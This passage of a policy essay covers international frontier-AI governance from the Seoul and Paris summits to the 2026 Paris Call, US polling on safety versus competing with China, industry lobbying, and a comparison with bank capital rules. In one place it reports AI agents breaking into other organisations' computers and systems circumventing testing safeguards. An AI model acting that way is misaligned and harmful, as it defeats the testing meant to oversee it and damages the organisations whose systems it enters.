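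The companies reasonably argue that if a competitor has already released a model that helps people make biological weapons, holding back a similar model prevents little additional harm. But a safeguard that a company may drop if others misbehave is least reliable when it matters most. Each company also judges for itself whether a competitor has gone too far, and it has a commercial reason to decide that one has. The Seoul text allows companies to change their approach if they publish their reasons, so the revisions may follow its procedure, but they are harder to reconcile with the promise not to build a model whose risks a company cannot control.

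Some of the Seoul commitments have since become law. Bengio had said in Seoul that voluntary commitments would need regulation to back them up. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, though they may revise them if they publish a justification. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies can still loosen their own thresholds under both regimes, but those that are large enough and sell in those markets can no longer decline to have a framework.

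### Paris and New Delhi

The French government called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave investment a prominent place. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion in private money for AI in France. The final statement promised "inclusive and sustainable" AI and covered access, jobs, energy use and market concentration. It praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the companies' commitments, but added no thresholds or new duties for frontier developers. One result was Current AI, a foundation that began with $400 million to support AI in the public interest.

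US Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and promised that the United States would remain the leading supplier. He also argued that established companies sometimes ask for safety rules to protect themselves from newcomers. That is a fair reason to examine who benefits from a rule, but the argument is weaker against rules that cover only the largest developers.

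The American government gave no detailed reason for refusing to sign, so Vance's speech is the best evidence of its reasons. The statement's language on inclusion and sustainability also conflicted with the new administration's politics, and the refusal may have had as much to do with that language as with AI safety.

Britain gave nearly the opposite reason. A government spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address hard questions about national security. This explanation was open to doubt because British ministers were then delaying their own testing bill, partly to avoid a conflict with Washington. But Britain later signed the Paris Call, which covers security much more fully, even though the United States did not. This makes the official explanation more believable than it was in 2025.

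India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The declaration focused on access to computing power, economic growth, skills and the use of AI in science. It relied on voluntary measures for security and set up voluntary platforms for sharing tools and knowledge. The United States signed this time. Signing committed it to little, since the declaration did not require model testing, and did not change American policy on international oversight. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025, as China Focus recounts, and repeated the point in Delhi.

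The network of government testing institutes also changed its emphasis, at least in public. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) reports that ten countries and the EU agreed at the summit to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

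The American and British institutes had already removed "safety" from their names, and a neutral name probably made it easier for the United States to stay involved. The members continued to compare testing methods, so the new name is weak evidence that they had abandoned the work. The name does fit a narrower role, in which the institutes measure what models can do and governments decide how much risk is acceptable.

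### The return of severe risks in late 2026

Governments' language changed again after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers in the summer of 2026. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal to keep the most advanced models under human control. It refers to recent systems "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. By the next day, its supporters included 21 countries and the European Commission (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. These requests go well beyond the summit declarations.

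Singapore supported the appeal and then proposed a legal structure for it. On 26 September its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, urged the UN General Assembly to explore a "Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, and leaves governments to negotiate more detailed duties later. Balakrishnan suggested that a new body might also set technical standards for AI. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was "too late to call for a halt" because of superpower rivalry and companies' financial incentives. He used this race as a reason to build common rules. *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Singapore proposed a smaller and faster step at a follow-up meeting of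 leaders on 28 October, an international pilot for reporting AI incidents.

The climate treaty that Singapore's idea draws on shows how competitiveness can block the later stage. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992. In 1997 its Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any follow-up agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries without also setting them for developing ones. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which contained the first binding targets. An AI convention could likewise attract many signatures but leave the difficult question of testing to a later agreement that the leading countries reject.

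Macron's Paris Call followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), published that day, lists six governments and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a version published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. It also adds "verification" to the areas that need immediate results. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

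Developers including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise revives, as a voluntary commitment, a requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047. The companies will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also agreed to publish evaluation results in a common format, share warnings of serious incidents and give whistleblowers confidential ways to report concerns.

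The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call is too weak. The text has no deadline and sets no common level of risk at which a company must stop. Signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, but this promise has little force where a government has no frontier standards, as in Canada and Britain. In France and the Netherlands, by contrast, developers already have to obey the AI Act.

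Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. According to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), he suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that the next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks.

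Guterres's call has a deadline, which the Paris Call lacked, but he cannot bind any government to it. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to take it up. The United States and China both have vetoes in the Security Council, and the American government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements such as the September accord with six companies.

### Lost commitment or wider membership?

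The language in Paris and Delhi was weaker partly because the governments that joined the later summits had different priorities. Most of them have no frontier developer, and many have too little computing power to use AI widely. Even the closing document of an AI safety summit in Barbados called on governments and investors to build AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A minister who wants affordable access to AI may still believe that catastrophic risk is real.

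Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all accepted the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so later declarations did not have to omit it just because more countries were involved. France had accepted it too, and both France and India then hosted summits with other priorities. Hosts strongly influence the agenda, and both governments wanted to present their countries as good places to invest in AI. The priorities they chose are better evidence of competitiveness framing than the number of signatures.

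The United States is the country that best fits the explanation that governments lost their commitment to safety. It endorsed the Bletchley declaration under Biden, but under Trump it refused to sign the Paris statement, signed the undemanding Delhi declaration and stayed out of the Paris Call. The change of government explains this shift at least as well as competition with China does, although Vance centred his argument in Paris on competition. France and Britain did not steadily lose commitment, since both turned their attention back to severe risks after the incidents of 2026 made those risks harder to ignore.

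A smaller membership also made the Paris Call easier to write. None of its nine governments hosts the headquarters of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, so they risked less by endorsing strict language than Washington would have. But those companies want to keep their customers in these countries. Canada, Japan, Britain and the Call's EU members could require the same tests of any frontier model sold in their markets, whether or not the United States and China sign, but the Call leaves that decision to each government.

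## Who wants the trade: voters, officials and companies

Polls offer little evidence that voters wanted governments to weaken, delay or drop frontier safety rules, even though most of the governments that did so answer to voters. In the United States, where pollsters have asked most often, most people say that leading in AI matters, but more choose safety than leadership when asked to pick between them. Meanwhile, AI companies and their investors have spent heavily to persuade officials that safety rules would help China.

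### What messages about a race do to opinion

In an experiment published in 2019, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, tested arms-race messages on 2,000 American adults. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, with the US and China investing billions in surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. Zhang and Dafoe then assigned people at random to four groups. A control group read nothing more, and each of the others read a short news article with one of these messages:

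- The US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

All four groups then rated two statements. One favoured more investment in military AI to keep up with China, even if that worsened the arms race. The other favoured cooperation with China, for instance on common safety standards, even if the US gave up some of its advantages.

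People weakly agreed with both statements, and their two answers were almost unrelated. Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The call to stay ahead of China had little effect.

This doesn't show that race talk is harmless. The control group had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured only what a further message added. Each group had only about 500 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably. Zhang and Dafoe also ran the experiment years before ChatGPT, and they asked about weapons and diplomacy rather than testing requirements for American companies.

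An undated survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, suggests that the China argument can move opinion on regulation. Initially, 19% of respondents wanted policies that allowed rapid AI development and 66% wanted limits. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible and 50% still wanted limits. The survey had no control group, and respondents may have guessed what the pollster expected when they were asked again after a warning about China. Still, the 14-point rise in support for rapid development is large enough to worry a politician who expects opponents to campaign on China.

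### Ratings and forced choices

Support for American leadership in AI is strongest when pollsters ask about it alone. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a spring 2025 survey in which 2,000 people rated the importance of that leadership from 0 to 10. About 72% gave it at least a 6, and 37% gave it a 10. RAND concluded that the public appears to regard winning the race as a top national priority, but the question can't support that conclusion because respondents didn't have to rank leadership against other priorities.

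More recent figures are lower. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called it extremely or very important for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too or not at all important. Pew used verbal answer options while RAND used numbers, so the gap between the surveys doesn't prove that opinion changed. Only 12% of Pew's respondents thought the US was ahead of China, while 36% thought China was ahead. Many Americans seem to think their country is behind without being very troubled by it.

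*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026 that gives some idea of how the public ranks several goals for AI policy. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

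Survey questions that force a choice come closest to the decision that governments face, but their wording varies a lot. In April 2026 the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, even if that potentially meant ceding the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a survey by the firm a year earlier, a majority had supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress.

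Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. It also found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% thought it would be a bad thing. In a separate question, 73% put safe development ahead of keeping the American lead.

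*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports an even wider margin in a Fox News poll of 1,001 voters. Napolitan News Service (2026) found a much narrower margin among 1,000 voters, using a question that presented regulation as the direct cause of a possible Chinese lead. The question described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) did not mention China.

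| Poll | Cautious answer | Competing answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33%, with 23% unsure |
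| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Regulate AI strictly because of its risks | Regulate minimally to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Ensure AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |

Naming China doesn't by itself produce a close result, since the Fox News question named it and had the widest margin. But that question asked about care, which is easy to support in the abstract. Napolitan's respondents had to consider strict government regulation and a drawback of it, and nearly a quarter couldn't decide. Napolitan's figures are probably a better guide to how a real bill would fare after a hostile campaign. Even in that poll, more people feared light regulation than feared losing the lead.

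So the polls that seem to conflict are compatible. A voter can want both US leadership and strict rules, choose the rules when a pollster forces a choice, and still not think about either very often.

Some poll sponsors have a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development. The Human Artistry Campaign, which represents musicians, writers and actors whose work AI threatens, paid for a poll in which guardrails were more popular than leading China in technology, as Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. Demand Progress, an advocacy group that favours regulation, found in *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) that its 2,000 respondents preferred more oversight to faster progress by 54% to 23%. Reuters,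 the Associated Press and Fox News also found majorities for caution, so the sponsors' interests can't explain the overall pattern, but they are a reason to distrust any single large margin.

### Seven countries

Most of these polls cover only Americans. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a choice experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and picked one from each pair.

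The proposals varied at random in three respects: whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, Lundgren and Tallberg could estimate how much each one affected the choice.

People chose proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was roughly four times as large as the gaps on who should write the rules and at what level. It was widest in Britain, Germany and the US, and modest in India. In China, safety proposals also did better, but the gap was too small to rule out chance.

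The preference is real but not overwhelming, and the experiment didn't ask people to give anything up for it. No proposal mentioned a rival country, a lost lead or frontier models. The experiment therefore shows what people want from AI regulation in general, but it is weaker evidence of whether they would still want it if they thought China would benefit.

These national results fit poorly with the idea that voters drove the retreat. Britons had one of the strongest preferences for safety, yet their government shelved its testing bill. Chinese respondents had one of the weakest, yet China has required security assessments for public chatbots since 2023. The survey came after most of these decisions, so opinion may have been different when ministers made them. But in late 2025, British ministers could have found public support for a testing law.

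Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others. Ministers and their advisers mostly come from this group, so their own instincts may lead them to underestimate public support for safety rules. But the comparison was exploratory, and the study sampled the public, not officials.

### Why politicians can disregard the polls

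Voters' preferences influence policy mainly when voters reward or punish politicians over them. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to handle it. A voter who wants stricter rules therefore has no obvious party to choose. In the Napolitan survey, only 15% of respondents were very closely following news about the government's use of AI.

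Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 34% of Democrats considered American leadership extremely or very important, so a Republican president who talks about winning is closer to his own voters than national averages suggest. But 77% of Republicans in a May 2026 Fox News poll put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, according to *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026).

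By the autumn of 2026, Ortutay and Sanders report, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and data centres had become an issue in major congressional races. Trump announced the voluntary commitments with six companies five weeks before the election. The timing suggests that public opinion may help explain the partial return of safety measures better than it explains their earlier removal.

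### How the China argument spread in Washington

The argument began to spread in 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes what followed. That year Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", meaning a crash programme to build AI as capable as people, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

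In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and some of its officials later came to believe that the first country to build human-level AI would gain lasting dominance. The Biden administration used the competitiveness argument mainly to justify restricting trade with China, and the Trump administration then used it to argue for lighter regulation at home.

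Companies use the competitiveness argument to support very different policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, opposes strict export controls and argues that America wins by sharing its technologies with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. In its submission on Trump's 2025 action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data. Because companies can use the argument to support whatever they already want, it is a poor guide to policy, even where the rivalry is real.

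*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 study of the Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024, describes senators taking up a link that industry witnesses had drawn between unrestricted AI development and American values. But witnesses normally speak before most senators ask their questions, so the order in which they spoke doesn't show who persuaded whom.

### Lobbying and donations

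The campaign against California's SB 1047 is an unusually clear example of the competitiveness argument being used against a specific safety law. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website urging Californians to contact their legislators because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The American Edge Project, a policy group funded by Meta, later ran advertisements on the same theme, and its chief executive argued that differing state laws would give China a chance to surge ahead. In May 2026, Capelouto's *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* cited a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures had paid influencers to portray China as a technological threat.

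The sums given to politicians have grown quickly:

- Trump's 2025 inauguration fund received $1 million each from Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, and the same from Altman personally.
- Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman in August 2025, raised more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour the industry and opposes policies that it says would help China gain AI superiority.
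- Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The six companies' gifts made up only about 2.5% of the $239 million inauguration fund, so they are weak evidence that the companies bought policy. The later sums are large enough to matter to a candidate in a close race, even one who gets none of the money but fears it will go to an opponent.

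People also move between the industry and government. David Sacks invested in AI companies before he advised Trump on AI, Sriram Krishnan came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, a military contractor. Companies may not need to lobby such officials, who already share the industry's view.

Transformer also has a stake. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on catastrophic risks. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it also funded RAND and another research centre that helped shape Biden's China policy. The article discloses these ties.

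### Sincere belief and the problem of cause

Transformer accepts that many people who make the China argument believe it. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the cold-war framing largely to government officials and policy experts who see AI as vital to national security. On this account, companies took up a concern that security officials already had.

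Belief and interest are hard to separate because they often lead to the same conduct. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay in 2024 arguing that the free world's survival depended on beating China to advanced AI. He then started a hedge fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests in chips, energy and data centres. He could have done this whether or not he believed the essay. People give better evidence of belief when they hold to an argument that costs them money. Dario Amodei's support for compulsory testing is partial evidence of this kind, since the tests would bind Anthropic, although a large company can bear their cost more easily than a small one.

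Many Americans distrust the AI industry's own proposals for regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (June 2026) found that 43% of 1,690 adults thought these proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while only 9% thought they mainly protected the public.

An argument can change policy whether or not the person making it is sincere. To show that lobbying caused a retreat, a researcher would need evidence that officials would have acted differently without it. Donors often support politicians who already agree with them. Trump promised to revoke Biden's order before the Brockmans made their 2025 gifts, so the gifts can't explain the promise. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after a campaign that warned about China, but he mentioned no rival country in his veto message. Donors don't always get their way. In June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6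 at the government's request, despite its executive's large gifts.

Academic critics of the industry face the same difficulty. In Trinity College Dublin's *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat*, Abeba Birhane, who led a 2026 study of corporate influence on AI regulation, said companies often claim that red tape can harm the national interest. But the team cannot draw a causal link between attempts at corporate capture and citizens' loss of influence, according to a comment in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

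The shortened review in Trump's testing order remains the strongest case for a link between lobbying and policy. It also suggests how companies can influence policy even when officials already want to win the race. Companies told the White House how long they thought the review should last. Voters told pollsters that they wanted safety, but few of them can have had a view on the review's length.

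## Bank capital rules: a full cycle of loosening, crisis, tightening and loosening

Bank regulation is much older than AI policy, so we can study what happened after governments loosened safety rules to keep up with foreign rivals. In 2000 Britain told its financial regulator to consider the country's competitive position. Britain dropped the instruction after the 2008 crisis and brought back a stronger version in 2023. The United States proposed a large increase in required bank capital in 2023 and, by December 2026, was about to vote on a cut.

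### Why a country might ask for less capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that belongs to its owners. A bank with $100 of assets and $4 of capital has borrowed the remaining $96 from depositors and other lenders. If it loses $5 on its loans, it has $95 left to cover debts of $96, and it fails. With $10 of capital, it would owe only $90 and would survive the same loss with $5 of capital left.

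Owners still often prefer less capital. If each bank makes a profit of 1, the owners with 4 invested earn 25% and the owners with 10 invested earn 10%. A bank with less debt pays less interest, but that closes only part of the gap. Owners also cannot lose more than they invested, so larger losses fall on lenders, deposit insurers or taxpayers.

A country that requires banks to hold less capital can therefore attract them, along with their jobs and taxes, while people elsewhere bear part of the cost if one fails. The American insurer AIG ran much of its ruinous trading in credit insurance through an office in London, and in 2008 the US government had to rescue it. If every financial centre competes by lowering its requirements, all of them end up with weaker banks.

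### Britain's light touch

The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 gave the Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's regulator until 2013, four objectives, including market confidence and consumer protection. Competitiveness ranked lower, as one of several principles the FSA had to consider. Ministers gave it more weight in speeches. In 2005 the prime minister, Tony Blair, said that respectable companies saw the FSA as "hugely inhibiting of efficient business", and his chancellor, Gordon Brown, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch".

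Officials in New York were worried about London in turn. A January 2007 report for the city's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, and Senator Charles Schumer warned that New York was losing financial business partly because of heavier American regulation. Officials in each city could now cite competition from the other as a reason to loosen regulation.

Northern Rock, a mortgage lender that relied on short-term borrowing from financial markets, failed first. In June 2007 the FSA let it calculate its capital requirement with its own risk models. This lowered the requirement, and the bank raised its interim dividend by 30%. The markets it borrowed from froze in August, and by mid-September depositors were queuing to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal audit found that supervisors had held only eight routine meetings with the bank in more than two and a half years, five of them on one day. The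 House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA had systematically failed in its duty. However, Northern Rock ran out of cash, so more capital might not have saved it.

Too little capital was central to the failure of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), which needed £45.5 billion from taxpayers. The FSA's 2011 report estimated that the bank's best-quality capital at the end of 2007, by the stricter definition adopted later, was about 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The report blamed poor management decisions, above all the purchase of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, as well as weak rules and supervision. Adair Turner, the FSA's chairman, wrote in the foreword that tougher demands before the crisis would almost certainly have met complaints that they harmed London's competitiveness.

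Turner had already reviewed the wider crisis in *The Turner Review* (2009). *Turner report published*, a trade-press summary, lists its three underlying causes: imbalances in the world economy, financial innovation of little social value, and serious deficiencies in capital and liquidity rules. Too much faith in self-correcting markets underlay all three. Turner also said that market discipline of banks' strategies had often been ineffective, according to The Global Treasurer's *The FSA Publishes 'The Turner Review'* (2009).

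The competitiveness duty was therefore at most a contributing cause. The FSA's belief in self-correcting markets would have favoured light supervision even without it, and international rules allowed banks to hold very little capital. Canadian law also requires the bank regulator to have due regard to banks' need to compete, yet Canada set capital requirements above the international minimum and capped banks' total borrowing, and none of its large banks failed. Canadian banks also relied more on ordinary deposits, so regulation does not explain all of the difference. But a regulator with a competitiveness duty can evidently still be strict if its government tolerates strictness. The British government showed little such tolerance before 2008.

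### The duty removed and restored

The Treasury accepted much of this diagnosis. In a 2010 consultation, it said there were strong arguments that excessive concern for competitiveness had contributed to the regulatory failure. When Parliament replaced the FSA in April 2013, it dropped the duty to consider Britain's competitive position and gave bank supervision to the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), whose main objective is to keep banks safe and sound.

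The competitiveness duty came back after Brexit, when ministers feared losing business to the EU and New York and had more freedom to write their own rules. Since August 2023 the PRA has had an objective, secondary to safety, to support the economy's international competitiveness and its growth over the medium to long term. It must pursue this objective in line with international standards. The new duty is stronger than the old one in one respect, because the PRA must advance competitiveness as far as it reasonably can and report on how it has done so, whereas the FSA only had to take competitiveness into account.

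The change had support from both main parties. A Conservative government passed the law after Britain's bank supervisor had gone ten years and four months without a competitiveness duty. In November 2024, Labour's chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said that rules written after the crisis had gone too far in some places. Around the same time, her colleagues were putting off their AI testing bill.

### An agreement against undercutting

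Governments had tried to stop countries from undercutting each other on capital rules well before the crisis. In the 1980s, American and British banks complained that Japanese rivals with very little capital could lend more cheaply. The United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard in January 1987, which put pressure on any country whose banks wanted to operate in New York and London. The next year, the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, extended the idea into a wider accord. The accord's stated aims were to make banks sounder and reduce competitive inequality between them.

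The 1988 accord, Basel I, required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets, a total that counts safer assets at less than face value. Home mortgages counted at half, so a bank with $100 of mortgages needed $4 of capital.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate many of these weights with their own models. Basel III followed in 2010 and required much more common equity, the owners' own money, which absorbs losses best. It set a minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets plus a buffer of 2.5%, with a surcharge for the largest banks. The final part, which the committee agreed in December 2017, limited banks' use of their own models, mainly through an "output floor" that stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give.

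The Basel accords are not treaties. Each country writes its own capital rules, and the Basel Committee can only publish an assessment of whether they comply. In 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", but the EU kept its main exceptions.

The final package was due to take effect in January 2022. The committee gave banks an extra year because of the pandemic, and governments then added their own delays.

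### The American proposal shrinks

American bank rules had already gone through a smaller version of the cycle. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold above which banks automatically faced the strictest rules, from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, collapsed in March 2023 with about $200 billion in assets. A review by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that weaker rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the collapse.

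Four months later, Barr and other regulators proposed the American version of the final Basel package. It would have raised common equity requirements by 16% across all affected bank holding companies, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026), and by 19% for the biggest banks, according to Banking Dive. These percentages are relative to the existing requirement, so a 19% increase would raise a 10% requirement to 11.9%.

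Banks fought the plan with formal comments and an advertising campaign. Critics said it would make loans more expensive and put American banks at a disadvantage to foreign rivals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*. The complaint about rivals had some basis. The European Commission had estimated that its version would raise capital requirements by 6.4% to 8.4% once fully in force, and the PRA later put the British increase at less than 1%.

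In September 2024 Barr outlined a revised plan to raise capital requirements for the biggest banks by 9%, half the increase he had first proposed. A Democratic president was still in office, so a change of party cannot explain this first retreat. Bank lobbying and doubts inside the Fed explain it better.

The change of party matters more for what came next. Michelle Bowman, who had opposed the 2023 plan, took over Barr's role in June 2025. On 19 March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies published three new proposals. The Fed also plans to change its stress tests, which estimate each bank's losses in a severe recession. Together, the proposals and the stress test changes would lower common equity requirements by 4.8% for the largest banks, 5.2% for the next group and 7.8% for smaller ones, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

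The 19% increase came from the Basel package alone, while the 4.8% cut is a net figure that also includes changes to the surcharge on the largest banks and to the stress tests. *US Fed proposes 4.8% net decrease in capital requirements for largest banks* (Roland, 2026) compares the two figures without that distinction. The net cut comes from the surcharge and stress test changes. The new Basel proposal by itself would still raise capital by 1.4% on average for some banks, according to Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins*.

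Barr, who had stayed on as a governor, was the only one of seven to vote against. In Barr (2026), *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr*, he counted more than 20 material departures from Basel III that weaken it. One concerns trading losses. Basel uses the standard formula as a floor for what a bank's own models may produce, while the American proposal uses it as a cap instead.

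Barr also objected to new weights in the surcharge. The Fed had intended short-term market funding, the kind that sank Northern Rock, to make up 20% of the largest banks' scores for systemic risk. Its actual share was about 30%, because the banks used more of it than the Fed had expected. The proposal scales that share back to 20%. Barr argues persuasively that heavier use of risky funding means the problem was bigger than the Fed had thought.

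In November 2025 the Fed had also relaxed the leverage ratio, which requires banks to hold capital against all assets regardless of risk. Supporters of that change had said it would matter little because the risk-based rules were strong. Less than four months later the agencies proposed to weaken those rules too. Barr estimated the combined effect as a 6% cut, or $60 billion, in the biggest banks' core capital requirement.

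Bowman's case for the cuts was mostly domestic. She argued that excessive requirements on low-risk activities had restricted credit and pushed business to less regulated lenders "without meaningfully enhancing safety and soundness". According to Roundtable Weekly, two Republican House committee leaders did mention competitiveness, alongside lending capacity and access to credit. Fear of foreign rivals was a supporting argument in Washington, and the officials in charge would probably have cut the rules without it.

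Large banks pressed for further changes when the consultation closed in June (Reuters, *U.S. banks to make final push on capital rule changes*, 2026). In September the Fed voted 6–1 to finalise its stress-test reforms, which include averaging results over two years (Campbell, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, 2026). Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected the Fed to finalise the capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026) dates the vote to 10 December.

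### Delay justified by another country's delay

Citing competitiveness, British and EU officials repeatedly postponed their rules because the United States had not settled its own. The EU then pointed to Britain's delay as well.

| Decision | What moved | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| EU, July 2024 | Trading rules, from 2025 to 2026 | American delay and fair competition |
| Britain, January 2025 | Whole package, from 2026 to 2027 | Uncertainty about American plans |
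| EU, June 2025 | Trading rules, from 2026 to 2027 | American and British delays |
| Britain, July 2025 | Use of banks' own models for trading risk, from 2027 to 2028 | Uncertainty about other countries' rules |

The EU's choice was more careful. It applied most of the package in January 2025 and postponed only the rules on trading, which a bank can move from Paris to New York fairly easily. Britain postponed the whole package, including the rules on mortgages, although British households are unlikely to get their mortgages from banks in New York. Waiting let British banks prepare for one set of changes at a time, but the threat of foreign competition justified delaying only part of the package.

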